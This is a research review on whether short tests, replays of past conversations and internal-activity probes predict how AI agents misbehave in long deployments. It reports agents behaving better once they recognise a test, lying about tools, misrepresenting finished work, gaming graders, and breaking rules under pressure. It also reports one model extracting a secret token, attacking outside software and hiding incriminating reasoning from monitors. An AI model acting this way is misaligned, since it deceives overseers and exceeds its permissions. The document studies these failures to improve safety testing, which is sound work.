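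A test can remain useful even after developers optimize for it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods that improved models' scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used and in Petri's longer audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each attempt trained a model for only about 30 minutes on one processor, and the checks were other tests, not long runs in real use. Developers can protect a predictor by keeping some of its test cases away from everyone who makes training decisions, and by replacing those cases once the results have influenced training.

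*Evaluation awareness.* Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents investigate 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations, and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Common giveaways were an artificial-looking environment and a task that the model recognized as a honeypot. A model with this ability could act normally on capability evaluations and behave better only on alignment evaluations. The shortcuts that agents take in capability evaluations may therefore be better evidence of their dispositions than their behavior in alignment evaluations.

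At least one recent model seems to behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a honeypot's instructions, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The results are tentative, and the line is much more explicit than a normal clue. Still, a tester who concluded from Fable 5.1 that awareness didn't matter would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, but appeared to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much.

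Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for barely estimating how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious, since *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use.

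Evaluation awareness can distort the results of direct tests as well as those of the cheap predictor. If an agent recognizes that both are tests, it may behave well in both, and the predictor will appear accurate even if the agent behaves worse in real use. Running more direct tests of the same kind would only add support for the wrong conclusion. Validation needs at least some outcomes from situations the agent believes are real.

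Making the test environment more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing tests. When AISI improved its software for running evaluations, models could no longer reliably distinguish real deployment records from the same tasks run inside a test. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from harmless real work by the nature of the task. This is difficult to fix in a honeypot, because it must give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and that opportunity may reveal the test.

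## Do short tests predict how agents behave in long tasks?

Questionnaires, single prompts and brief simulated scenarios cost very little, so they are the obvious predictors to try first. They often rank models in roughly the same order as a longer test does, if the longer test resembles them. They are much worse at predicting how often an agent will misbehave, and some failures appear only after the agent has built up a long history.

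Questionnaires have been the worst predictors. In PropensityBench, models that nearly always called the harmful tool unsafe still used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios under pressure, depending on the model. Because every model gave nearly the same answer, the answers couldn't be used to tell the most careful model from the least careful.

### Seven safety benchmarks and what training brought out

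In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks could predict misbehavior that developed later. They trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The scores came from another model that simulated a user and rated the user's satisfaction. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that bad advice or flattery could earn a high rating.

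The researchers used three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model is a life coach for people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse, and its instructions state when a user is insecure and easily persuaded. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant whose users are considering something harmful for the first time. One user, an aspiring fashion model, asks whether to start smoking to stay thin. The assistant has to infer from the tone of the message that the user wants approval. The third environment tests whether the model shifts its political answers toward the user's ideology.

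A separate judge model scored how harmful or flattering each response was, from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated

gap = average score with gameable users − average score with other users,

and recorded the largest gap that each model reached during training. The gap measures how far a model singles out the users it can exploit, so a model that gave everyone equally bad advice would have a gap of zero.

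The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and the gap. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behavior, so a useful benchmark should have a strongly negative correlation. With 11 models, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is beyond about ±0.62.

| Measured before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
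| Machiavelli (ethics in text games) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| BBQ (social bias) | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| DiscrimEval (discrimination) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| RMSE (calibration of confidence) | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| *Model size* | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| *General capability* | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |

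Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and the benchmark measures how readily a model adopts the user's stated opinion. The benchmark predicted the gap well in Action Advice, where exploiting users also depends on working out what they want to hear. In Therapy Talk, the instructions already describe the user's weakness, and the role of therapist encourages caution. Larger models seem to respond better to both cues.

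Eshuijs and colleagues tested this explanation by making Action Advice more like Therapy Talk one step at a time. Casting the assistant as a therapist alone removed the link between larger size and more exploitation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users had a small and unreliable effect. When they also removed the differences in writing style, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk.

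Even the −0.87 correlation may be less useful than it looks. General capability predicted the gap in Action Advice slightly better, at +0.90, and earlier research found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the benchmark may have partly measured capability. DiscrimEval's correlation was significant in two environments but with opposite signs, so a tester who validated it on Therapy Talk and then relied on it for political questions would have picked the wrong models.

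Testing the models before training didn't help much either. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero. The 4-billion-parameter model changed sharply about halfway through training and finished with a larger gap than the two smallest models in its family.

These results concern small chat models that kept learning after the benchmark. Forecasting how a model will change is probably harder than forecasting what a finished model will do in a longer run. Still, the study shows that a predictor can work in one situation and fail in another that looks almost the same.

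### A short test inside a longer one

PropensityBench is more relevant to this question because each run begins with what amounts to a short test of up to 12 interactions, before the first of 12 pressure messages. If a run lasts the full 156 interactions and the agent keeps its whole history, the agent does less than 1% of its re-reading in this opening stage.

Sehwag and colleagues ran 12 models through scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. On average, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios in the opening stage, without pressure, and in 46.9% by the end. The published scores for the two stages have a rank correlation of 0.64. This figure somewhat overstates how well the short test predicts behavior under pressure, because failures in the opening stage also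 count toward the final score.

One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is responsible for much of the disagreement, and without it the correlation rises to 0.87. But it is exactly the kind of model a safety tester needs to catch. These are the five models that used the harmful tool in fewer than 5% of scenarios at the start:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
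| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% |

A developer who approved every model below 5% would have treated these five as about equally safe, even though the worst misbehaved more than seven times as often as the best under full pressure.

Pressure may matter more here than length. When models used the harmful tool, they did so at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12, and some nearly always did so right after a new message. For many models, a shorter test with strong pressure might therefore work almost as well as the full one. GPT-4o is an exception because it failed at an average level of 5.8. Sehwag and colleagues always raised the pressure gradually, so their results don't show how models would behave in a test that started near the highest level.

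Small details of a short test can also make its results misleading. When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's rate of using it under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model's instructions still named the tool and described the damage it would do. A short test that gives harmful tools obviously sinister names may mostly measure whether a model notices those names.

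### Do different kinds of misbehavior go together?

*Pressure Reveals Character*, the study of 37 behaviors described earlier, offers some support for inferring one kind of misbehavior from another. Its scenarios cover honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness to attack, acceptance of human control, and scheming, and many get harder only if the model shows signs of giving way. In one, the model criticizes a business plan, and the user then claims experience at a startup accelerator. To pass, the model must stick to its criticism unless the user offers real evidence.

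Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50, its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, though it often gave different reasons from the human raters.

Across 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between pairs of behaviors were positive, with an average of 0.54. One underlying factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 7.8%. Petrova and Burden suggest that future evaluations might save money by testing a few well-chosen behaviors instead of all 37.

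This would work better for estimating a rough overall grade than for predicting any particular danger. A correlation of 0.54 means one behavior accounts for about 29% of the variation in another (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Self-preservation, the earlier exception, had a loading of −0.11 on the general factor, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With 24 models, a value that small is hard to distinguish from zero, so the general score is almost no help in predicting self-preservation. The same judge also scored every behavior in the same format, which may make the behaviors look more closely related than they are. Nobody has yet checked these scores against what the models do in real use.

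The two benchmarks differ on how strongly capability correlates with behavior. In PropensityBench, the correlation between a model's rating on a popular chatbot leaderboard and its use of harmful tools was only about 0.10. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between general alignment and a broad capability index for the 19 models that had both scores. Differences in the models and capability measures could explain some of this gap. More capable models may also be better at recognizing what a conversational scenario is testing. Eshuijs and colleagues found both strong positive and strong negative correlations with capability, so it would be unwise to use capability as a stand-in for disposition.

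### Goal drift

The tests described so far mostly give the agent one dilemma each. In a long task, the agent also accumulates a history. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) argue in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that agents then fail in ways no single-step benchmark reveals. One of their examples is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built the original experiment in *Technical Report*. An agent manages a stock portfolio over several simulated quarters with a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders push it toward profit instead, without telling it to change its goal. Drift is the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit its goal, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60%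 under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

All four models drifted to some degree, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. In another version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a time and then switch back. The longer it pursued the opposite goal, the more it drifted.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Over 30 quarters, every model had almost no drift except GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison. But low drift in this test did not mean that a model would recover from drift that had already begun. The researchers then gave the models a 30-quarter history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue for another 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting.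 The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Menon and colleagues also ran a short test that should have predicted these results. The system prompt told the agent to maximize profit, and a user message immediately after it told the agent to minimize emissions. The researchers recorded how often each model followed the system prompt over 10 quarters. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed it in every run, which fits their resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B had the next-best result but drifted readily in the longer simulations. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on the short test but resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B.

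Menon and colleagues conclude that the short test is a poor predictor, though they give no correlation coefficient. This may be due as much to the test's content as to its length. A model may follow the user's latest instruction because it treats the user as entitled to change the goal, which is different from losing track of the goal under pressure.

Length did seem to matter when the agents had to switch goals, as most models drifted more after a temporary phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16. But the size of these effects depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest, most models recovered well from the history they inherited.

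### Rules lost in a summary

A scaffold can lose a warning or a rule when it drops old text or when it replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affects instructions. Each scenario begins with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule.

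Seven models each attempted nine tasks three times. None broke the rule while it was still in the conversation. After the conversation was summarized once, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate varied from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a further experiment, the rate reached 78% after four rounds of summarizing. A short test that keeps the rule in the conversation gives every model the same perfect score, so it can't predict which models will break the rule later.

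Violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number, rose by only 6 points. The second increase was smaller because models often refuse requests to break general safety norms without being told to. A safety benchmark that covers only those norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

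Chen also had some models work from summaries written by other models. On the five tasks with company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Its good result in the main experiment therefore came from how it writes summaries. The rule-breaking is better described as a failure of the whole system than as a disposition of the model.

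Given this cause, checking whether the summary still contains the rule may be another cheap way to predict violations. In 81 runs that three AI judges reviewed, the agent never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary did not. With only 18 runs, the true violation rate when the summary keeps the rule could still be as high as about 15%, but this method checks directly for the cause of the violations. Restoring the rule word for word after each summary reduced violations to zero.

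### Obstacles that build up

Agents may also break a rule they can still see after repeated attempts to follow it have failed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. The agent searches for trains and finds that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After more searches, it decides that the traveler's urgency justifies an exception and books a flight. When the request contains no urgent language, the agent also finds no way to meet the deadline without flying, but it refuses.

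In a preliminary study, Jiang and Tang extended travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps, compared with the 10 to 20 typical of such benchmarks. The agents followed fewer of their constraints in the longer runs. Compliance fell more for users' explicit requirements, such as budgets, than for common-sense constraints.

Their main experiment compared low and high pressure, using urgent requests and tasks that the agent often couldn't complete within the rules. The score is the average share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied at each step:

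| Model | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 |

The five models ranked almost the same under low and high pressure, with only Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B trading places. A random ordering would match this well only about 4% of the time. But the scores fell by anywhere from 0.034 to 0.224, so a tester couldn't have predicted the high-pressure scores by subtracting a fixed amount from the low-pressure ones. GPT-4o completed more of its tasks under high pressure (69%, compared with 61%) while following fewer rules, so a capability test that recorded only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

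### How many studies compare short tests with long ones?

To find out whether short tests predict how agents behave in long tasks, researchers have to give the same models both kinds of test and compare the results. A study that only shows agents failing in long runs can't establish whether a short test would have predicted the failures. Arike and colleagues, for example, varied the length of their simulation but had no separate short test to compare it with.

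A search of the literature turns up one study that did this on purpose, by Menon and colleagues. Three others allow a similar comparison, although they changed more than the length:

| Study | Easier test | Harder test | Did the easier test predict the harder one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues | Conflicting instructions over 10 quarters | Trading simulations of 30 quarters or more | Poorly, except for the two GPT-5 models |
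| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 interactions without pressure | Up to 156 interactions with rising pressure | The order fairly well, the rates badly |
| Jiang and Tang | Low pressure | High pressure | The order well, the size of the fall badly |
| Chen | Rule still in the conversation | Rule summarized | No, because every model had a perfect score |

The models kept their order best when the harder test put more pressure on the same kind of choice. The order did not hold when the longer run introduced something the short test lacked, such as another agent's mistakes or a missing rule. With 5 to 12 models in each study, this pattern is only a reasonable guess. All four studies also used simulated tasks of modest size, and none compared a short test with work that would take a skilled person several days.

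## Can replaying past use predict how a new model will behave?

A developer can try to predict how a new model will behave by having it write the next reply in old conversations with users, instead of writing a short test. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation and has checked the forecasts against what its models later did in real use. For ordinary chat, most forecasts of how often a behavior would occur were within a factor of two of the real rate. There is much less evidence for coding agents.

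### How Deployment Simulation works

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for help with a spreadsheet, corrected its first answer, and then asked it to confirm the totals. OpenAI's researchers keep the conversation through that last request, delete GPT-5.2's reply, and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. They do this for a large random sample of user messages, after software removes identifying information.

An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add anything important to their list, write grading instructions for each item, and freeze those instructions. The forecast for each problem is the share of new replies that contain it. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers use the same graders on a sample of its real conversations and compare the rate of each problem with the forecast.

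The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

### What replay saves

Replay is cheap because the model reads a long history once instead of rebuilding it step by step. The hypothetical 400-round run described at the beginning would cost $44.72 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Having a new model write one response at a random point in that run would cost a little over $3 on average, even with no discount for cached text.

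Replay saves less when the reply is a long piece of agent work. If the 400 rounds consisted of four user requests with 100 rounds each, replaying the last request would cost about $22, roughly half the price of the full run. If the user had made only one request, replaying the reply would mean repeating the whole run. Replay therefore saves the least on long, unsupervised tasks, which are the most expensive to test directly.

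Replaying past use also saves labor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a one-time cost for infrastructure, after which testers can reuse existing graders and take situations from old conversations instead of inventing them.

### The test on GPT-5.4

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The analysis covered 20 categories, including disallowed content, such as hate, and misaligned behavior, such as lying about tools.

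OpenAI filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The team began looking at those rates on April 21. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Here are six of the GPT-5.4 results, as cases per 100,000 replies:

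| Problem | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the misuse of web search as a calculator. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

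Across 60 problem-model pairs, forecasts and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Some problems are always about 100 times as common as others, which makes a high correlation easier to get. On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

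#### Large changes

The simulation did better at predicting large changes. OpenAI compared it with its Challenging Prompts evaluations, which use real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

These percentages come from 13 cases, all about disallowed content, and only four of them involved GPT-5.4. The simulation was correct in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they produced no unsafe answers from either the old model or the new one, so they couldn't indicate the direction of change. Across all categories, including misaligned behavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

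A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it is more useful to know how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. In the published results for disallowed content, it predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in about 12 of 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in all but two of those. That is a good record for a small sample, though some of the actual changes were much smaller than predicted.

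#### No overall gain over last time's rates

The previous model's rates were a harder forecast to beat. OpenAI scored each forecast with

loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies, and K is the number that contained the problem. A forecast has a low loss if it made the observed count likely. The simulation had a lower loss than GPT-5.2's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). By a simpler measure, the ratio of forecast to observed rate, it was closer for 8 of the 11 problems that changed by at least 1.5 times, and for only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

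The average depends heavily on a few common problems. The simulation's 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts added more to its total loss than its 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were about nine times as common. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, while the old rates would have led by much more if lying about tools were excluded. Safety testers might prefer a score that gives more weight to rare and serious problems.

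After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. They also corrected a mistake in the estimates from difficult prompts. That correction weakened the evidence that the simulation was better than those estimates, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047. They published all the versions and don't treat the final result as confirmation of their hypothesis. Their openness makes the study more believable, but the corrections also show how easily one number can change the conclusion.

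### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ observed rate).

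The first ratio measures the effect of using old conversations. In the second, the model and the conversations match those in real use, so any remaining difference comes mainly from the simulation's conditions.

Those conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced them perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since addressed that difference, but they need another blinded forecast to measure how much the change helps.

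OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows that some biases remained in April. It warns that removing personal details from conversations might make some replies look like fabrications when they weren't. Before GPT-5.5's release, it used GPT-5.4's conversations to forecast that about 0.056% of the new model's replies would break the harassment policy if no other safeguards were in place. Comparing its forecasts with GPT-5.5's real traffic would be a cleaner test than the GPT-5.4 study, because nobody revised the forecasts after the release.

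### Finding problems nobody was looking for

The audit is meant to find new kinds of misbehavior, for which the developer has no earlier rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have detected it before release. The old conversations didn't have to contain the behavior, since GPT-5.1 produced it in its own replies.

The audit found the only significant new misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during this period. The problem was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

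For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new type of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of real replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. The threshold assumes that the audit always catches a behavior with at least ten examples among the roughly 700,000 conversations, so the result is weaker if the audit can miss such behaviors.

### Do models recognize a replayed conversation?

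To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers gave complete GPT-5.2 trajectories to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations, depending on the type. Traditional evaluations were often identifiable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

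The result was similar for GPT-5.2's reasoning. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 62–76% of runs in alignment evaluations.

This is a large advantage over honeypots, but the comparison favored the simulation because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from replies that an older model wrote. Even if the averages match, the model could still recognize the test in the few conversations where misbehavior would be serious. A forum reply about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists tool errors and unexpected file changes as typical triggers for suspicion. Agents run into both in ordinary work.

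### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's reply may include hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation. If the new model acted on live systems during a test, it could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, but without working tools, it would behave unnaturally.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. In the test, GPT-5.5 wrote new final turns, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tool results.

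The imitator had the original trajectory, so it could return the same result if GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4. It also had a database of past tool results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code from the time of the original task, in which it could run commands.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated ending for the same task and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with the basic imitator and 49.5% with all the aids, where guessing would give 50%. The simulated endings were therefore plausible to that particular judge, but a plausible tool result can still be wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next.

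#### What the researchers validated

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in its real work, roughly within the margins of error. This supports the tool simulation, but it doesn't validate a forecast for a new model, because GPT-5.4 was likely to repeat many of its original calls, and the imitator could copy the original answers. The researchers acknowledge that the original trajectory is less useful when the new model takes a very different path.

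The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no observed rates to compare them with. In the system card, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as treating existing work as its own. About 0.01% of final turns from each model reached severity level 3, meaning behavior a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

The monitor that assigned these levels recognized familiar problems well. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated level 3, its sensitivity was 97.6% over repeated gradings. OpenAI then removed each known category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of misbehavior. The monitor rated 95% of the level 3 cases level 2 or above, but fewer than half level 3. Human reviewers mostly read cases at level 3 and above, so they could easily have missed a serious new problem.

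#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's turns level 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

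Both models did the same tasks, so easier work can't explain Astra's apparent improvement. But the monitor judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the improvement may be misbehavior the monitor missed. The severe flags were for actions, such as deleting data or disabling monitoring, which should be easier to detect without the reasoning than lies or deliberate underperformance.

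The simulation was also less convincing with these models. The judge, now GPT-5.6 Sol, picked Astra's simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Some of this gap may come from Astra's habits rather than flaws in the simulation. Even without the tasks where either model showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags, so awareness expressed in the models' reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

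### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can replay public chats. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share their chats. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations at Fable 5.2's prices would cost about $4,800, plus grading, if the conversations and the new replies each averaged 1,000 tokens.

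In OpenAI's study, forecasts from WildChat were worse, as expected, with a mean error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a problem 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most outsiders would also have to grade responses without seeing the model's reasoning. For misaligned behavior, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the mean error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance. In the related analysis by Sheahan and Carroll, hiding the reasoning increased the error most for concealed uncertainty, where the error became about three times as large.

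The old chats could still reveal a new model's quirks. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, even though people wrote those messages before anyone knew about the behavior.

Researchers can also use public chats to compare different companies' models. To produce the ranking they compared with Petri's, Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 chats with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. When a different OpenAI model judged them, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore looks stable, but both judges could share a preference for OpenAI's models.

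WildChat is a poor source for agent tests. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. This probably contributes to the much larger errors on agent-related problems described earlier. Outsiders would need public records of long agent tasks, including the state of the files and tools. Such records would be much harder than chats to share without exposing private information.

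### What past use can't show

Like any form of sampling, replay tends to miss rare events. OpenAI puts the detection limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest selecting riskier conversations and correcting for the selection afterward, as in importance sampling.

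Use also changes over time. For a typical problem, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. OpenAI therefore suggests replaying the most recent conversations, which should help with gradual shifts. But old records contain what users asked of a weaker model, so replaying them can't help with tasks that people will give an agent only once it can do them. A developer who gives the new model more tools or lets it work alone for days also has no record of such use to replay.

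The replay of 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra produced no flags at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. AISI tested Astra in a situation that ordinary work may never contain, a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. AISI knew to test this situation because other models had already attacked real software projects.

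## Can a model's internal activity predict dangerous behavior?

Short tests and replays measure what a model writes and does. Probes are small classifiers that instead use the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each word. They have become good at detecting lies and sabotage as they happen, but the tester still has to run the agent, so this saves little. To replace a long run, a probe would have to predict misbehavior before the agent reaches a dangerous situation, and there is no good evidence yet that one can.

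### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To build a probe, researchers record these numbers on examples they have already labeled. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, started with 306 true facts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each fact twice, once instructing it to be honest and once to be deceptive. They cut the last five words from each fact so that the model could still finish the sentence truthfully or falsely, and recorded activity only on the remaining words. Those words were identical in both versions, so any difference in activity came from the instructions.

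The next step is to find weights that separate the two groups. The simplest method subtracts the average activity on the honest examples from the average on the deceptive ones. A new text then gets the score

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the model's activity on the text, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (3, 1) on deceptive examples and (1, 2) on honest ones. The weights would be 2 and −1. With b at zero, a text with activity (3, 0) would score 6, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. Logistic regression, a common alternative, adjusts the weights to separate the labeled examples as well as possible. The tester then picks a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

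Predicting behavior from a model's internal activity takes very little extra computing, because the model produces that activity anyway. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probe that performed about as well as monitors built from language models while using up to a million times less computing.

### AUROC and false alarms

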